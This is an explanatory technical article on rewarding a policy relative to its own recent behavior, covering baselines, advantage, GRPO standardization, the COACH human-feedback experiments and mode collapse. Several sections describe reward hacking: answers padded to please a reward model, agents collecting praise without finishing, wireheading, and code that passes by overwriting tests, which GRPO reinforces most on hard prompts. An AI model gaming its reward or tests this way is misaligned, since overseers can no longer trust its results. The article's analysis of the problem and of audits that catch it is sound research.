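# Rewarding improvement over a policy's own recent behavior versus fixed absolute standards

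## Absolute and relative rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numeric reward, and training then updates its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. An absolute reward depends only on the task and what the system did. A relative reward depends on how the action compares with the same system's other current or recent actions. For a pupil, a pass for scoring at least 50 out of 100 is an absolute reward, and praise for beating last month's mark is a relative one.

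A relative reward compares a policy with its own recent behavior, so the target moves as the policy improves. The policy always has something left to aim for, and the scale of the scores hardly matters. But no score counts as good enough, and many small gains in score can add up to behavior nobody wanted.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

The system in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. This reward is absolute because the same temperature always earns the same reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is usually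 a whole answer y, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train on a proxy reward (a score they can compute) instead of the true reward (the quality they want). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it does not rank answers in the same order as the true reward. Order is the right criterion because a proxy that adds ten points to every answer's true reward gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them correctly.

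The most common proxy for human judgment is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the network to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r₁ and r₂ are the network's scores:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with Lambert's book), conclude that comparisons between answers cannot determine the overall level of the scores, so developers must either fix the level by convention or use only the rankings. A trained reward model does give absolute rewards in the sense used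 here, because its score depends only on the prompt and the answer. But its zero point is arbitrary, so a "pass mark of 5" has no meaning until somebody decides what 5 stands for.

Because the proxy is imperfect, developers usually also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that is most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge is the KL penalty. It grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from those of the reference model q:

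D(π‖q) = Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.37. It rises steeply when the policy favors answers that the reference model almost never gives. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that without it the policy may drift far enough from the reference model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

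### The update, and why a baseline costs nothing

Write θ for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for its average reward. Policy-gradient methods move θ in the direction that raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here E is an average over answers drawn from the policy, R(x, y) is the reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. In practice, the training algorithm samples some answers, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, and moves the parameters along the average.

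The trouble with this recipe is noise. If all rewards are positive, every sampled answer gets a push upward, the worst included. The method works only on average: probabilities must sum to one, so a harder push on the good answers eventually squeezes out the bad ones. With a handful of samples the average can be far off. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that answers above b become more likely and answers below it less likely. For any b that does not depend on the sampled answer, the expected change to the update is

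E[ b ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = b Σ ∇π(y|x)

= b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

In the first line, b can move outside the sum only because it is the same for every answer. That line also uses the fact that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The second line follows because the probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Han and Hu (2026) give a compact explanation of the same result in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The policy gradient is a covariance between the reward and the direction term, and adding a constant to one of two variables doesn't change their covariance.

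In the proof, b can depend on the prompt, the date, and everything the policy did before, so it can be a running average of the policy's own recent rewards. Subtracting this average compares the policy with its recent self at every step, but the expected update is unchanged and still follows the gradient of the expected absolute reward.

The most natural baseline is the average reward that the current policy earns in the same situation. What remains after subtracting it is the advantage:

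A(x, y) = Q(x, y) − V(x)

The advantage of answer y to prompt x is Q − V, where Q is the expected reward after giving y and V is the policy's expected reward on x. Advantage is therefore relative to the policy's own performance. An answer with an expected reward of 4 has an advantage of 1 when the policy averages 3, and −3 once the policy averages 7.

V is unknown, so developers often draw a group of answers to one prompt and use the group's mean reward in place of V. Strictly, this breaks the condition in the proof, because the mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated. Leaving that answer out of the mean fixes the problem, and Han and Hu show that the two versions differ only by a constant factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers. This factor changes the length of the step but not its direction. With rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, for example, the best answer exceeds the mean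 of the other three by 1.33 and the mean of all four by 1, a ratio of three quarters. The same factor applies to the other answers.

The guarantee can fail in practice. Large training systems often generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two programs assign the answers slightly different probabilities. Developers correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, and many cap the ratio to keep the update stable. Han and Hu point out that with a cap, the weighted direction terms no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update.

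### One example in numbers

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, and they score 2, 3, 3 and 4. Weeks later, after training, four new answers to the same prompt score 6, 7, 7 and 8. Many methods standardize each group's scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation here is the square root of the average squared deviation, as defined in *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on planning for robots. In both groups, the deviations from the mean are −1, 0, 0 and 1, their average square is 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.71.

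| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 7, 8 |
| Group mean | 3 | 7 |
| Standardized | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Fixed pass mark of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The standardized numbers no longer contain the absolute level of the scores, so nobody could tell the poor week from the good one using them alone. The objective is still to raise absolute scores, because subtracting the mean leaves the expected update pointing in that direction in both weeks.

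Dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread of rewards within a group, which subtracting the mean leaves intact. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standardization turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a prompt whose answers barely differ influences the policy as strongly as one whose answers differ ten times as much. This changes how much each prompt counts, and the baseline identity does not justify that change. *PearlVLA* accordingly describes its standardized signal as a biased substitute for the gradient of the raw expected reward.

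The fixed pass mark, by contrast, gives the update a direction only while some answers pass and others fail. Today no answer passes, so every reward is 0 and the update is zero. Later all four answers pass and every reward is 1. By the identity above, a reward that is the same for every possible answer contributes nothing to the update on average.

The training signal disappears because of the threshold, not because the reward is absolute. The raw score is also absolute, and it still gives the 8 a higher reward than the 7s. Whether the signal should disappear depends on the scorer. If the gap between 7 and 8 reflects a real difference in quality, a pass mark of 5 discards useful information. If the gap is an accident of the reward model, it is sensible for training to stop there.

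### Where the comparison can enter

Training can compare the policy with itself in four places: the estimate of the update, the reward, the reference model, and the selection of survivors.

A comparison used in estimating the policy update serves as a baseline. GRPO, for instance, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Such a comparison reduces noise without changing the objective, as long as the baseline is independent of the sampled answer and each answer's reward depends only on that answer.

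Putting the comparison in the reward can change what the policy is trying to achieve. Suppose the reward is 1 for beating the policy's recent average and 0 otherwise. In the example, that average is 3 today and 7 a few weeks later, so an answer worth 6 earns a 1 now and a 0 then. The policy also gains nothing from beating the average by a wide margin instead of a narrow one. Defining the reward as "score minus last week's average", however, only subtracts a baseline, since last week's average is the same number for every answer to the prompt. The goal changes when the comparison's effect depends on the answer, as it does with a threshold or with rewards that depend on what else is in the group. For group-dependent rewards, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that even subtracting the group mean changes the objective. Each answer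 influences the other answers' rewards, and through them its own baseline, so the condition in the proof fails.

The reference model can be a more recent copy of the policy instead of the original one. The KL penalty then measures distance from that recent copy, even if the reward stays absolute. The policy can move far from the original through many small changes, each lightly penalized, because the penalty never measures the total distance.

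Selection works on whole policies. A developer trains several copies side by side, deletes the weak ones and duplicates the strong ones. Four copies that score 2, 3, 3 and 4 have the same ranking as four that score 6, 7, 7 and 8, so here too the absolute level of the scores has no effect. Averaging over answers does not cancel the effect of the comparison, because the comparison decides which parameters are kept, including those of a copy that scored well by luck.

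A comparison can be harmless by construction only when it is used in estimating the update. A relative reward, a moving reference model or a contest between copies of the policy may do no damage in a given system, but no mathematical identity guarantees this, so one has to check each case.

### Four questions for every case

Over-optimization means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward have stopped raising the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both new and old prompts, while the quality the proxy was meant to measure declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its peak during optimization to its value at the end. Comparing the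 policy with itself may make that peak come earlier, later or at the same point, depending on the case. Standardization gives some reason for concern because it keeps the signal at full strength however small the remaining differences in proxy score become.

Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy rather than doing the intended task. A policy might pad its answers because the reward model favors length, or repeat rare words that happen to raise the score. Hacking is a way of earning reward, so it differs from over-optimization, which describes how the true reward changes over a training run. A policy can hack from the first step, without any early rise in quality. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, comparing the answers by subtracting their mean cancels the error, but it doesn't correct flaws that favor some answers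 over others. Suppose the answer that scores 4 in the example gained one point from padding, so the true qualities are 2, 3, 3 and 3. After standardization the padded answer still receives 1.41, the highest value in the group, while the two unpadded answers of equal quality receive 0.

Drift is movement of the policy away from its starting behavior, whether or not quality improves. Training is meant to cause some drift. Researchers measure it as KL divergence from the original model, and they call the amount a training run can use its "KL budget." Comparing the policy with last week's version doesn't show how far it has moved from the version of a year ago, so it is important to check in each case whether anything still ties the policy to a fixed point.

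A stopping criterion is the rule that ends training. With a fixed pass mark, the rule can be to stop when nearly everything passes. A standardized reward has a mean of zero in every group throughout training, so the rule has to come from raw scores or from outside the training signal. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after a set number of consecutive declines in a separate evaluation, regardless of the reward model's score, and keeps the best version saved up to then. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Stopping early may forgo true reward that further training would have gained, and they also derive bounds on that loss.

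## Human trainers who praise improvement: the COACH experiments

The training program usually subtracts the baseline from the reward. When a person watches the learner and gives the reward, they may have already done the subtraction by praising an action only if it is better than what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this and then built a learning algorithm on the result. They call feedback policy-dependent if the response to the same action in the same situation depends on how the learner has been behaving.

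Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Policy-dependent feedback would explain this, but so would trainers getting tired. A better test keeps the action the same and changes only the learner's earlier behavior.

### The dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad," "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

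After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from punishments, such as scolding and a mild electric shock, to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Each dog made three walks. Its behavior on the first two was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and on the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers had programmed all the walks in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. They compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was the same in every group.

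| Earlier behavior | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The table reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether a group's ratings lie mainly on one side of zero. A separate test found a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the group with the bad dog differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple tests), while the other two did not differ from each other.

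People praised a step when it was an improvement and scolded the same step when it wasn't. The evidence for the difference between groups is stronger than the evidence for the praise itself. The praise is only borderline significant, since a Z of 1.71 would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

However, the ratings do not closely match the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but participants gave it −18.3. Perhaps they also judged the dog against a fixed standard, the shortest route, which the instructions had given them. Or they may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of correction. The experiment shows that a learner's history can change the sign of human feedback, but it does not show that people report advantages.

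### Three training strategies

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful as well as common. They take three strategies from behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that deals with training by reward and punishment:

- Diminishing returns: the trainer gradually stops praising a good action as the learner adopts it.
- Differential feedback: the trainer gives stronger feedback for larger improvements or setbacks.
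- Policy shaping: the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, and scolds it once the learner can do better.

Feedback equal to the advantage, A = Q − V, produces all three. The paper's example has one situation and three actions, ranked from worst to best. Suppose their values Q are 1, 2 and 4. A learner that nearly always picks the worst action has an average value V of about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and earns praise. Once the learner nearly always picks the best action, V is about 4 and the middle action has an advantage of about −2. This change of sign, which happens when V passes 2, is called policy shaping.

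To see the diminishing returns, suppose the learner picks the best action, worth 4, with probability p and otherwise picks the worst, worth 1. Then V = 1 + 3p, and the advantage of the best action is 4 − V = 3(1 − p). This is 1.5 when p is 0.5, 0.3 when p is 0.9, and zero when the learner always picks the best action. The advantage also gives differential feedback, because it is by definition the size of the improvement.

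### The COACH update

The algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one component (the actor) is the policy, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH a person replaces the critic. When the policy takes action a in situation s and the trainer gives feedback f, the parameters θ change by

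Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the step size. This is the ordinary policy-gradient update with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum if the feedback averages Q(s, a) − v(s), where v can be any function that does not depend on the action. By the baseline identity, a trainer can therefore report either the action's full value (v = 0) or its advantage (v = V).

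In this idealized form, the comparison with recent behavior affects only the estimate of the update, even though a person makes it. Trainers must guess the policy's probabilities from the behavior they watch, but a wrong guess about V does no harm on average as long as it shifts the feedback for every action in that situation by the same amount. This condition covers the size of the feedback as well as its sign, so a trainer who presses only "good" or "bad" does not meet it in general.

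People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event, so Real-time COACH, a version for live training, assigns their feedback to an action several steps back. It also spreads the feedback over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent update directions.

### A robot that unlearned after praise

The main comparison was with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an older method that treats feedback as a fixed standard. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe its core as a regression. The program predicts the feedback each action will earn in each situation. After every response from the trainer, it moves the prediction part of the way toward the number it received. It always picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

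This works if an action deserves the same score every time. If the trainer's praise fades as the learner masters the action, the prediction falls too.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The five target behaviors involved a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away from it when it was near. The robot learned all five with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three that the trainer taught directly, not the two that combined separately taught parts. For one of those two, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder.

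They also built a case to isolate the problem. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was in view and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to train TAMER to stay near the ball, then trained it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

For example, suppose the program predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and moves each prediction 60% of the way toward new feedback. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, zero feedback means no change, so even weak positive feedback makes the action more likely.

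This robot study was qualitative. The only trainer, a co-author of the paper, deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns. The study shows that a skilled trainer can get good results with COACH, but it didn't test how well an ordinary user would do.

The conference version adds a controlled simulation. On a grid like the dog's, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes the sum of future rewards. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

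With rewards for the task alone (5 for reaching the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell), Q-learning did best. COACH did poorly until the researchers let feedback affect earlier actions. With fixed praise for every correct step, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning failed because it learned to collect praise without finishing. With feedback equal to the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER's median run caught up after about 10 episodes, but 29% of its runs did not improve within 100 episodes, and 14% of Q-learning runs were still failing after 100 episodes.

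Q-learning's failure under fixed praise is a case of reward hacking, and advantage feedback removes its cause. If outcomes are certain and future rewards count in full, the advantage of a step from s to s′ with task reward r is

A = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The V terms cancel around a closed loop, so the total praise equals the task reward earned along the way. An agent therefore gains nothing by walking in circles unless the task rewards it. This holds for a fixed policy, but V changes as the policy changes, which may be why Q-learning still performed poorly.

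The simulated TAMER also differed from the one on the robot. The simulated version's rule, as printed, adds a fraction of each feedback to a running total, so weak praise could never lower a score. The 29% of runs that failed therefore need a different explanation from the one for the robot.

### What later analysis found about convergence

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines COACH under three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the trainer reports the immediate reward of each action. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action is the one they had in mind and 0 otherwise. With advantage feedback, the trainer reports the action's advantage.

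They criticize how COACH handles discounting, the convention that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. The original COACH leaves out this factor. In their example, going left is worth about 14 in the long run and going right about 10 at once. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1. Shah and colleagues restore the factor in a variant called E-COACH and prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though, as is usual for policy-gradient methods, possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point.

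E-COACH credits each piece of feedback to every earlier action in the episode, including actions that had nothing to do with it. In the proof for advantage feedback, this misplaced credit cancels on average because the policy's later actions have an average advantage of zero by definition, leaving each action credited only with its own advantage.

Shah and colleagues are less clear about the original algorithm. They report in the abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but their detailed discussion criticizes it only for reward and policy feedback. For advantage feedback, they write that COACH "should converge," citing the original argument. The missing discount still changes how much each situation counts in the update. This matters little if the policy has separate parameters for each situation, but it could change the result when situations share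 parameters, as they do in a neural network.

Their own small simulation also partly contradicts the earlier one. On a 10 by 10 grid, Q-learning did well under all three kinds of feedback, including advantage, while TAMER again had difficulty with advantage feedback. Q-learning's earlier poor results may therefore depend on the task and settings.

### When feedback stops working

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained an agent in Minecraft. Two of the authors were the trainers. In 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than a hundred feedback signals, they taught the agent to find a gold block and to patrol a room. They gave less feedback as the agent improved, and almost none near the end of the patrol task.

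In the original COACH, the policy doesn't update when the trainer gives no feedback. Training ends when the trainer is satisfied, so a fixed idea of "good enough" determines when to stop, even though the feedback during training is relative. Deep COACH, the Minecraft version, also reuses stored feedback, so praise for a mediocre action that was once an improvement may be out of date when the program replays it. Arumugam and colleagues saw brief lapses late in training and traced them to replayed updates, though they describe them as ordinary forgetting.

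They also report that the original COACH sometimes "locked" into repeating one action, after which no amount of feedback could change its behavior. They suspected that the cause was the jump from a detailed image to a handful of actions. The update formula may also contribute, because feedback on an action with probability p changes that action's score in proportion to 1 − p. At a probability of 99.9%, negative feedback has one five-hundredth of the effect it has at 50%. Deep COACH avoids this with a strong bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.

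### Weddings, parties and unlimited reinforcement

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that the advantage itself pushes policies toward this kind of certainty. They use "mode collapse" to mean that a policy ends up giving nearly all its probability to one action. They focus on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, but expect the same problem in policy-gradient methods generally.

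In their example, a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding," which earns a reward of 1, or "party," which earns 0.5. Each word has a logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. The probability of "wedding" is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the logit of "wedding" minus the logit of "party." Both logits start at 0, so each word starts with a 50% chance.

The program also keeps an estimate v of the average reward. It starts at 0 and, in this example, then equals the previous reward. After each completion, the program adds the advantage R − v to the logit of the word it chose.

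Turner and Einhorn propose an alternative, the action-conditioned temporal-difference error (ACTDE). It replaces v with q, a separate estimate for each word, so the reward for "wedding" is compared with the estimate for "wedding" rather than the average over both words. The table shows the two methods on the same four completions.

| Completion | Advantage R − v | P(wedding) | New v | ACTDE R − q | P(wedding) with ACTDE |
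|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.73 |
| party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.62 |
| wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.62 |

With the ordinary advantage, every "party" lowers v, so the next "wedding" again scores above average. The same reward therefore keeps raising the logit for "wedding" without limit. With ACTDE, the updates stop once the program has learned each word's reward, and the logits settle at those rewards, 1 and 0.5.

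Einhorn tested both methods on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had three layers and a vocabulary of two symbols, "cooperate" and "defect," and it played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly settled on alternating between the two moves, which was the best strategy under the rewards in this game. ACTDE alternated at first and then drifted toward a mixture. The results were inconsistent over ten trials and changed with details of the implementation. Turner and Einhorn lean toward thinking the policy was slowly becoming uniform, which would mean it was losing what it had learned from the rewards. They call that possibility "pretty disappointing."

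A planned comparison on text adventure games produced no result because the models couldn't learn the games. Turner now believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than originally assumed in the post.

One commenter replied that v swings because the example sets its learning rate to 1, not because of how the advantage is defined. The commenter thought the real problem was too little exploration, with the policy committing to what has worked so far before it has tried the alternatives enough. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate and maintained that the oscillating estimate had caused the collapse in the example.

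### Does the baseline cause the growth?

With two words the question has an exact answer. Let p be the probability of "wedding" and b any baseline, including zero. A policy-gradient method changes z by (1 − p)(1 − b) when the model writes "wedding" and by −p(0.5 − b) when it writes "party." Weighting each change by how often it happens gives

p(1 − p)(1 − b) − (1 − p)p(0.5 − b) = 0.5 p(1 − p)

The baseline cancels, as the identity requires, leaving p(1 − p) times the gap between the rewards. This shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero. With a step size of 1 and average updates, a policy starting at 50% needs about 26 steps to reach 90%, 215 to reach 99%, and 2,020 to reach 99.9%. The logit therefore grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

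The rule in Turner and Einhorn's example is slightly different. It adds the whole advantage to the chosen word's logit and omits the factors 1 − p and −p. With an exact average for v, however, the expected change in z is still proportional to p(1 − p). Swings in v add noise around that expected change, which supports the commenter's claim that the swings don't cause the collapse. A steadier estimate of v would not stop z from growing. Removing the baseline under this rule makes z grow faster, by nearly 1 at every step when the model almost always writes "wedding."

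The cause is the objective. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, which rises until p is exactly 1, and no finite logit makes p equal 1. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) also argue that, in problems with several good solutions, maximizing expected reward causes collapse onto a few outcomes, and that the usual explanations, too little exploration and weak regularization, are incomplete.

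Exploration is still a problem, but a separate one. If a third completion were worth 2 and the model had never tried it, the model would become less likely to discover it as its confidence in "wedding" grew. In the two-word example, the model has tried both words and settles on the better one.

Whether that certainty is bad depends on the reward. Another commenter gave the example of a policy that earns 10 for saving a life and loses 10 for a murder, which should collapse entirely onto one action. Turner holds that rewards shape how a model makes decisions and need not indicate what is best, so a finite amount of reinforcement should be enough. If the gap of 0.5 between "wedding" and "party" is only a quirk of a reward model, continuing to train toward certainty is over-optimization.

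The policy will stop at a finite point only if the objective changes, and a KL penalty changes it directly. If z₀ is the reference model's logit difference and β is the strength of the penalty, the slope of the penalized objective with respect to p is 0.5 − β(z − z₀), which is zero at z = z₀ + 0.5/β. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each word 50%, the policy stops at a probability of 0.62 for "wedding," the same point where ACTDE stopped.

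If q moves only a fraction η (its learning rate) of the way toward each new reward, the successive errors for "wedding" are 1, 1 − η, (1 − η)² and so on, which add up to 1/η. In this example, ACTDE therefore amounts to a KL penalty, with η having the same effect on the final policy as β. But if q were exact from the beginning, the expected update would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

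A finite limit can still be very close to certainty. When pizza earns a reward of 10 and cookies earn 11, ACTDE ends with a 27% probability of pizza and 73% of cookies. Turner and Einhorn also consider a policy that can earn 10 for eating pizza or 100 for wireheading (tampering with its own reward signal). They put the final probability of pizza at about 0.02%, but their own formula gives a probability below 10⁻³⁹ for a reward difference of 90.

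## Scoring each answer against others to the same prompt: GRPO

In the "wedding" example, the training program kept one running estimate of the average reward. A language model answers thousands of prompts, and each prompt has its own average reward. PPO therefore trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict that average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network and estimates the average from the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

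### The algorithm

For each prompt, GRPO takes four steps:

1. The policy samples a group of G answers.
2. A scorer gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The program standardizes the rewards, so answer i has the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program updates the policy, using Aᵢ as the advantage of every token (word or piece of a word) in answer i.

A cap limits how much one batch can change the policy, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a reward model. The model reached 88.2% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH. Many later projects replaced the reward model with a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In both cases an answer's reward depends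 only on that answer, and rewards that depend on the rest of the group raise further problems.

Step 3 subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction is close to harmless, since it only multiplies the expected update by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, but the division changes the objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right."

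Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length, which penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition math, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about as high. The test removed both divisions at once and mainly showed an effect on length, so it provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

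### What the division optimizes

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The average reward is p, so without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the update follows ∇p, the gradient of the success rate.

The variance of such a reward is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). In a large group the standard deviation is therefore close to √(p(1 − p)), and the divided update is

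∇p / √(p(1 − p))

To find the objective with this gradient, differentiate 2 arcsin √p:

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, the gradient of 2 arcsin √p is exactly the divided update. GRPO thus raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, while Dr. GRPO raises the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches nearly the same result and also shows that rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, approximately raises log p.

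The arcsine gives more weight to changes in success rate near 0% and 100%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 11% adds 0.48 to 2 arcsin √p, as does raising it from 89% to 99%, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Dr. GRPO gives all three improvements equal weight.

Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt. For a single prompt, their gradients also point in the same direction, because the division only multiplies ∇p by a positive number. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division therefore changes how much each prompt counts when the policy cannot improve on all of them at once.

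The size of this shift depends heavily on group size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much of the total update comes from problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. It uses the model's success rates over 64 attempts at each of the 215,608 problems in Big-Math. With very large groups, the division raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, in a simulation that started from the same range of difficulty, the division raises it only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because groups that small seldom contain both right and wrong answers to such problems.

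### One success in eight

If k of the G answers are right, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each right answer then has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight:

| Right answers | Right, divided | Wrong, divided | Right, undivided | Wrong, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
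| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight answers, a lone success gets √7, or about 2.65, times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio is 1.75. Subtracting the mean therefore already favors rare successes, and the division strengthens the effect.

This is useful if the lone success is a new insight into a hard problem. But the formula depends only on the number of answers that passed. If one answer in eight passes by overwriting the test, it also receives an advantage of 2.65. On an easier problem, where six other answers pass legitimately, the same exploit receives 0.38. So GRPO reinforces exploits most strongly on the prompts that the policy cannot yet solve.

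In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming and arithmetic tasks with a check that the models could fool, and used a limited budget for a stricter check that caught the exploits. On the programming task, when they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, exploits fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they chose groups at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still exploits at the end.

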